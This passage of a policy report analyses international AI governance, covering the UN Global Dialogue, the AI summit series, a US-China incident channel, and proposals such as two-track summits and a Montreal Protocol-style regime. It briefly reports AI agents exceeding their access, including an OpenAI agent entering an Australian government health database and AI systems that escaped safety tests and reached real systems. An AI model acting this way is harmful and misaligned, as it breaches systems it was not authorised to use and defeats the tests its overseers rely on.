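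The Safety Report has apparently had influence here too. California's reporting rules draw on it, and specialists at the private discussion said its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, a report that one government commissioned has shaped rules in both leading AI powers, which no UN text on AI has yet done.

The arrangements differ in who has to report incidents and who finds out about them. The EU requires companies to report, the Advisory Body wanted governments to volunteer information, and the OECD's database can include only incidents that become known. Some jurisdictions, including the EU and California, require reporting by law. But if an American company's agent broke into a ministry's computers in Malawi, none of the arrangements in the table would clearly require the company to tell Malawi's government. The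 Global Dialogue would be a natural place to raise this gap, since its members include both the countries where companies build AI agents and those where the damage may occur.

Company safety frameworks show a different kind of failure, in which summits do not follow up on a commitment. In Seoul, 16 companies promised plans for managing severe risks, but later summits set up no check on those plans. The closest thing to a follow-up came from scientists. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and the Panel added that developers still set their own risk thresholds without outside verification. That evidence has now reached the UN, but no meeting of governments is yet responsible for comparing the promises with the results.

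### Passing results on

In April, López told reporters that the chairs of the first Global Dialogue wanted it to connect existing initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The United Nations programme gave the subject two sessions on the second day. One covered the experience of existing governance initiatives and how they complement each other. The other was the 90-minute closing plenary, titled "Dialogue of Dialogues".

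It did not live up to its title, because none of its keynote speakers or panellists could commit the OECD, the G7 or the next summit to anything. In their summary, the chairs then called for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" (UN Innovation Network version) and offered the UN as the place to work on it. The four areas of convergence don't assign the work to anyone.

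Some results have passed from one forum to another, nearly all of them into the UN Dialogue. The ITU offered "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", the summary of its 2025 AI dialogue, as an input. A network of civil society groups, companies and researchers made submissions during and after the New Delhi summit, according to the Global Network Initiative. The Scientific Panel must present its report at each Dialogue and plans to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes. There is no clear example yet of a forum outside the UN using something from the Dialogue, but the chairs' summary has been out only since September.

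One participant in the private discussion after the Dialogue thought the UN's most plausible role was as "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing bodies through relationships it already has rather than writing new frameworks. This was a remark, not a worked-out proposal, but such a role would be cheap and might be easier for the United States to accept than a UN body that sets rules.

The UN differs from a conductor in that the G7, the OECD and WAICO have not agreed to follow it, and the General Assembly has no authority over them. Coordination would also start from those bodies' existing agendas, which most of the 118 countries had no part in writing. A UN that only coordinated could not supply new arrangements, such as a global fund for AI capacity.

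The UN also struggles to coordinate its own agencies. Oweke describes UN bodies that compete for shrinking donations by fighting over mandates, lobbying governments to strengthen their own at others' expense, and giving self-serving advice about the rules. He saw this from the negotiating side, and his account helps explain why states cut the agencies' names from a draft of the resolution. The Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group, considers the Scientific Panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same issues. This objection seems wrong about the science, since neither agency has a group of independent experts with a mandate to assess AI every year, but it is easier to defend as a complaint about duplicated meetings.

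The newest example of overlap is the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched with Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce on 2 July. It has about 44 members, including heads of state or government from Estonia, Namibia and Togo, UN agency heads, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, and chose as its priority the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is close to the Dialogue's second theme, AI divides. The commission may raise money that the Dialogue can't, because its members control budgets. But ministers from countries without a seat on the commission now have another body to follow.

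Overlap can also be useful. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, accepts that several bodies working on one problem can experiment and learn from each other, though he finds this a "very glass-half full" view of current diplomacy. The two scientific reports support Maas's view, since the newer one used material from the older one, which then made room for it. The July calendar supports Chesterman's doubts, because a small government has to spare someone to attend a second meeting, whereas a second report only takes some time to read.

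### The sequence in 2027

The next round has a more deliberate order, at least inside the UN:

- **Before the Dialogue:** the Scientific Panel's first full annual report
- **3–4 May:** the second Global Dialogue, in New York
- **21–22 June:** the AI summit in Geneva, which Switzerland is organising
- **From September:** the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact

The Panel's report informs the Dialogue, and the Dialogue's chairs send a result to the Compact's review, where states may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The Geneva summit is not formally part of this process. It opens seven weeks after the Dialogue closes, and if Switzerland follows the practice of Paris and New Delhi, officials will be finishing the summit's declaration during those weeks. Some of them will also be working on the UN text.

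The timing would allow Switzerland's declaration to take up points from the Dialogue, which would then reach the Compact's review with the support of a second group of governments. The Paris declaration mentioned the UN process and the New Delhi one did not, so whether this happens will depend on the host and on what the United States will sign. South Korea could help, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and now co-chairs the Dialogue with Saint Kitts and Nevis.

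### Agreeing "common understandings"

The two new chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, have a harder task than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who could write a summary on their own authority. Williams and Cha also have to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. They were appointed on 16 October 2026, six and a half months before the New York session.

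A common understanding is weaker than a commitment. Governments might agree that child safety is a priority area, and on the reasons, without promising to pass a law. Even so, a common understanding would be the first text on AI governance that states had agreed through the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) predicts that the task will shape the choice of themes and the consultations, and set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes. It also cites the first chairs' warning that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

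Child protection is the easiest candidate for agreement. It drew wide support in Geneva, and the Panel plans a brief on the subject. AI incidents may be the next easiest. Developing countries will presumably insist on capacity-building, which meets opposition only when the text mentions funding. Binding rules, export controls on chips and any new UN institution look unachievable by September.

The two leading AI powers will have a lot of influence over how far the text goes. On 23 September 2026, France chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. At the meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreed UN text on the priorities of AI governance, even a softly worded one, is close to what he was warning against. China took the opposite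 position at the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

But the rivalry still allows some agreement. In July, specialists at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. By October the two countries had made their narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal may give the chairs a subject on which both governments have already accepted some cooperation, and which matters to countries without AI companies of their own. It could also take that subject away from the chairs, if the two governments prefer to handle incidents between themselves.

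Interest among other governments is high. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Most of those governments would lose little by agreeing to a short list of priorities, while a long text would give each of them something to object to.

The consultations will also take place under a new Secretary-General, since António Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office. His successor can't cancel the Dialogue, because the member states set its mandate and the President of the General Assembly appoints its chairs. But the Secretary-General controls how much staff time and attention it gets, which matters a great deal because the Dialogue has no budget of its own.

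Guterres's own initiatives, including the child safety pledge, the capacity-building network and the global fund that he promoted in Geneva, are more exposed to a change of Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls building on them a key task for his successor, who may not want to do so. The United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so the job is unlikely to go to anyone either country considers hostile on AI. A cautious new Secretary-General could keep the network and the pledge, which cost little, and quietly stop asking for the fund.

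## Small groups or all countries: the arguments tested

Within five days in September 2026, governments dealt with AI in groups of three different sizes. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. On 26 September, the United States and China announced a channel between them for handling AI incidents. All that week, the General Assembly's 193 members were giving speeches in New York. The Center on International Cooperation describes the UN's processes as a place where the other efforts "might eventually meet", but whether they should depends on what small groups can do alone.

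### The case for small groups

The usual argument for small groups is that few states host the companies that build frontier AI, so those states could reduce the gravest risks by agreeing among themselves. Small groups are also said to agree faster, and on more, than large ones. If all this is true, inviting everyone else takes longer and adds little safety.

The claim about hosting is correct. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the leading computing power, and Okolo and Raji report that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. They also cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, more than most countries could spend on one. But this supports a much smaller group than most advocates have in mind. The G7 leaves out China, as the inner circle at Bletchley Park did, and both groups include several countries that host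 no frontier developer.

The host states could probably reduce some of the gravest risks by themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow development until safety work catches up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but didn't help work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A slowdown would need the American and Chinese governments to trust each other, and it would hardly matter whether countries such as Paraguay agreed.

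The United States has the power to restrict frontier AI, but how it uses that power can change with an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the learned numbers that make up a model). Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and warn each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the safety channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks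 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Still, the two presidents reached an agreement on a subject that the UN's Global Dialogue could not have discussed, because its mandate excludes military AI.

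The host states are less able to manage alone once something has gone wrong. The OpenAI agent got into a government health database in Australia, which was not one of the two countries in the new channel. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, so far more countries matter for misuse than build the models.

Britain organised its summit in about a quarter of the time that the UN needed for the first Dialogue. There is also some evidence on depth, because the G7 and the Global Dialogue both took up child protection in the summer of 2026. The G7's commitments included safety by design, age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues. The chairs of the Global Dialogue named child protection as a particular concern in their areas of convergence but listed no measures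 there. The comparison is a little unfair to the chairs, because they were summarising a discussion, not negotiating a text.

Small groups can also drop subjects quickly. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, an international scientific report, national safety institutes and the companies' promises. The scientific report has continued, but the British and American institutes were renamed within two years, and no later summit checked the companies' promises.

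### Large numbers, or one government?

The American record doesn't fit the idea that the number of countries involved caused the refusals in Paris. The United States signed with 27 other countries in 2023, refused the Paris text, which had 57 signatories, in 2025, and signed with 89 others in New Delhi in 2026. China also signed in New Delhi, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

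A change of government better explains the American refusal to sign in Paris. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But the Trump administration also signed in New Delhi, so the wording must have mattered as well. Most likely, the new administration had different views about what it would sign, and India offered a text it could accept. Inviting only ten countries to Paris would not have changed those views. Britain had also changed its government since Seoul, but its stated reason for refusing, the national interest, is too vague to test.

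The statement of 22 September 2026 shows that a fairly small group can still lack the countries that matter most. The 21 countries that signed it wanted AI companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that could verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text is much stronger than the New Delhi declaration, presumably in part because its drafters did not need those six countries to sign.

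### The case for including everyone

Supporters of universal forums also argue that people affected by AI should have a say in how governments control it, that companies and criminals can evade rules that leave out many states, and that states comply more readily with rules they helped write.

Political theorists call the first of these the all-affected principle. Advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, want AI governance to "centre the voices of those most affected", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. Okolo and Raji explain that this would change who takes part, because many developing countries depend on AI systems that foreign companies trained on Western data and that often suit local conditions badly. Users in these countries suffer from the systems' mistakes, but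 their governments had little part in setting the standards.

This is a good argument for a say, but it doesn't by itself justify one seat per government. India has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, yet each country has one vote in the General Assembly. Some governments also represent their people poorly. Aneja and Gupta point out that power is unequal within countries as well as between them, and want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's findings. A forum could include all 193 governments and still get little input from the people who use a badly translated medical chatbot.

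Chesterman thinks the best argument for worldwide participation may be that a regime has to be global to work. He compares AI to terrorism and cybersecurity, where people can move or hide their location, and expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions. This is not yet a pressing problem for training frontier models, because a company can't easily move to a country that lacks electricity and chips, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips.

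Evasion is a bigger worry for smaller models and for misuse. A gang that uses AI for fraud needs only one country where the police leave it alone. The cost of reaching any given level of capability also tends to fall, so more countries will be able to host dangerous systems. But for now the Global Dialogue makes no rules, so it doesn't close any loopholes, however many countries attend.

The claim about compliance has the least evidence behind it. Okolo and Raji describe how the EU's data protection law became a model for countries that had no part in drafting it, so governments will adopt rules they didn't write. They also cite critics who fear that borrowed rules fit poorly with local norms and with what regulators can enforce. If those critics are right, a country's role in writing a rule may matter more for whether the rule works there than for whether it is adopted. Taking part doesn't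 guarantee lasting support either, since the United States helped to agree the Seoul texts and changed course within a year. Nobody can test the claim properly for AI until a universal text requires something specific.

### Weak texts and easy talk

The main objection to universal forums is that when every government has to agree, the most reluctant one decides how much the text contains. Even the Center on International Cooperation, which favours a UN role, accepts that including every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". Negotiators weakened the Dialogue's planned outcome in 2025, which supports the objection.

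But that weakening came from seeking consensus, and the General Assembly can also decide by vote, as it did when it appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. A majority could pass a demanding resolution on frontier AI in the same way, but the United States could then ignore it. Governments in a universal forum face much the same choice as the 21 countries did in September, between a weak text that the leading AI powers accept and a stronger one without them.

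Talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging example. Government experts have met every year since 2017 under a UN weapons convention, and Chesterman finds that countries have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments the more able they are to deploy such weapons. It is easier for a country to support limits on weapons it doesn't have. For the same reason, a large majority of the world's countries could sincerely support limits on frontier AI, yet this might have no effect on the companies developing it.

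Starting with a weak text can still make sense. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew partly because governments deliberately sought wide participation before deep commitments. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it came into force in 1976. The precedent is encouraging, but the process took 28 years, which is a very long time in AI.

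Another criticism is that universal forums let powerful states talk without committing themselves. China, for example, is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking that position while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely. Aneja and Gupta think dialogue alone has limited effect, because the problems come from economic and geopolitical structures that the meeting doesn't address.

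The criticism is fair, but it also applies to small groups. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI came with no public explanation of how it would work, and governments in Seoul planned proposals on risk thresholds that the Paris text didn't mention. One advantage of a universal forum is that statements made there are public, so Malawi can quote China's words back to it the following year. It isn't clear that this would embarrass anyone into acting.

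Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chesterman takes a similar view of international institutions in general, since it took two world wars to produce the League of Nations and the UN. The incidents of 2026 were far smaller, but the 21 countries mentioned AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained access to real systems, and the American-Chinese channel is specifically for incidents. Both responses came from small groups. The Global Dialogue had met two months earlier and won't meet again until May 2027, so it could not respond. An annual meeting is of little use in an emergency unless it has already prepared something for governments to use.

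### Fair procedure and good results

Velasco and colleagues define a summit's legitimacy as its broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority. This leaves out good results, a second source of legitimacy. People may accept a decision because they had a fair part in making it, or because it works. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to block models that could help someone design a dangerous virus, and this prevented an epidemic. Malawi would benefit without having had any say, and most people there would probably be glad of the agreement. But the same rule might cut off a model that Malawian laboratories used to track cholera. The two governments might not find out, and Malawi would have no right to ask for a correction. Fair procedure is useful even to someone who cares only about results,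 because absent countries can't easily report the harm that a rule does to them.

By this standard, the Global Dialogue has reasonably good procedure on paper but few results. The early summits produced results, but some did not last, and the procedure was poor. The small groups need results more, because an excluded country has no other reason to accept their decisions.

### Two tracks at the summits

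Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, proposing to split the summits into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would negotiate how to govern the most capable AI. Track 2 would be open to more countries and cover how AI can serve the public interest.

The memo proposes choosing core members by criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. It names 16 likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

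This list includes China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, which were not in the inner circle that met on the second day at Bletchley Park. Adding China is a big improvement, because a core group on frontier AI makes little sense without it. Thirteen countries that attended the full Bletchley summit would lose their place in the main negotiation, including all three African ones (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and both Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile). None of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count is on the list.

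The core group's members would also choose the host from among themselves two years ahead and set the Track 1 agenda. The host would set the Track 2 agenda. Either the host would invite the other countries or a committee of core members would propose them. The memo recommends concentrating political declarations on Track 1, so Track 2 countries might have nothing important to sign. Switzerland, which will host in 2027, is not on the list and could not have bid unless the core group had admitted it.

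Leading AI companies would gain a place in Track 1, perhaps as observers. Governments need their technical knowledge, but it would be odd to admit Google DeepMind to the negotiation on frontier AI and not Nigeria. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and according to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation.

Velasco and colleagues defend the smaller group partly by arguing that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They wrote this before the Global Dialogue existed, and its creation strengthens their defence. But the Dialogue can't make decisions about frontier AI either, so countries outside the core would still have no say on it.

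Later events also cast doubt on whether the core group could agree. Of the 16 likely members, at least seven, counting the European Commission for the EU, backed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, and six did not sign it. Those six may not oppose it, but a smaller group would not remove the disagreement between Germany and the United States. Track 1 would be more useful for narrower work, such as comparing test methods. A few rotating regional seats would make it fairer without making it much larger.

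### Regional sessions that feed the UN

Aneja and Gupta want the Global Dialogue to work through recurring regional meetings with the mandate and resources to shape its priorities. The UN has already done some of this. According to IT-Online, the chairs of the first session began holding thematic and regional consultations in January 2026. Unlike consultations that end when the chairs have heard enough, recurring meetings would let participants follow up on their proposals and complain if the chairs ignored them.

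Small and distant countries would gain the most. In Geneva, a minister who spoke in the second plenary had little more than three minutes. If the UN's 12 Pacific island members met in Fiji for six hours, each could speak for half an hour, and most of their officials would have a much shorter journey.

Speakers at regional sessions might lose some of their audience, however. American and Chinese officials would have less reason to attend, and would read a summary instead of hearing the minister. Countries with a powerful neighbour could also lose out. Tonga would do well in a Pacific session, but if the UN used its usual regional groups, Tonga would share one with China, India and 51 others. Cost is another difficulty, because the Dialogue has no budget of its own for even one meeting. Existing gatherings, such as those of the African Union, ASEAN or the Pacific Islands Forum, could do some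 of the work more cheaply.

### Small groups that report to everyone

Another arrangement would let small groups keep making decisions but require them to explain those decisions to all countries. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead. A duty to explain would be more modest, and the United States might find it easier to accept.

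The September statement contains parts of such a system. Its signatories want governments and regional bodies to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to the expertise needed to judge AI systems. The new international body they suggest would also bring states together when AI capabilities passed agreed thresholds, which would partly solve the problem of the annual timetable.

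A minimal version wouldn't need a new body. The United States and China could tell each Global Dialogue how many alerts they had exchanged and what kinds of failure had caused them. Other countries would gain information and a chance to ask questions in public, but no vote. The two governments may well resist the loss of secrecy, since an alert could reveal an intelligence operation or a weakness in a company's security. Delaying the reports and removing technical details would reduce that risk. American officials might still see this as a step towards the "global governance" they reject.

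The G20 could act as a bridge, since its members include the leading AI powers and the African Union. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. African countries would have more say in the G20 than in the proposed Track 1, although most would still share the African Union's single seat.

Of the three designs, reporting seems the easiest to start because it takes no decision away from anyone, but for the same reason it would change the least. It can also be combined with the other two, and Track 1 would be much easier to defend if it had to answer questions at the UN each year.

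### What the Montreal Protocol can teach

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with about two dozen signatories, including the United States, and every UN member has since joined. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, and Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope.

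The treaty made staying out expensive and helped developing countries afford to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a producer could gain little by moving to a country outside the treaty. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it, so countries that joined late gained some control as well as money.

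In an AI version, the countries that make chips could start with rules on testing. They could limit exports to countries that refuse the rules, and set up a fund to pay for regulators and computing power in poorer countries that accept them. This would give the 118 countries a better reason to join than an invitation to sign a finished declaration, especially if they also helped to run the fund.

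But the comparison fails in several ways. Inspectors can measure a chemical in tonnes, but they have no agreed unit for dangerous AI capability. Customs officers can stop a barrel of refrigerant more easily than a copied file. Chesterman adds that the climate crisis has proved very hard to manage despite a fairly clear scientific consensus and much more time, and that AI moves fast without such a consensus.

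The politics are different too. In 1987 the American government supported the treaty, and chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes for the products they were giving up. A frontier AI company has no safe substitute to sell, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for.
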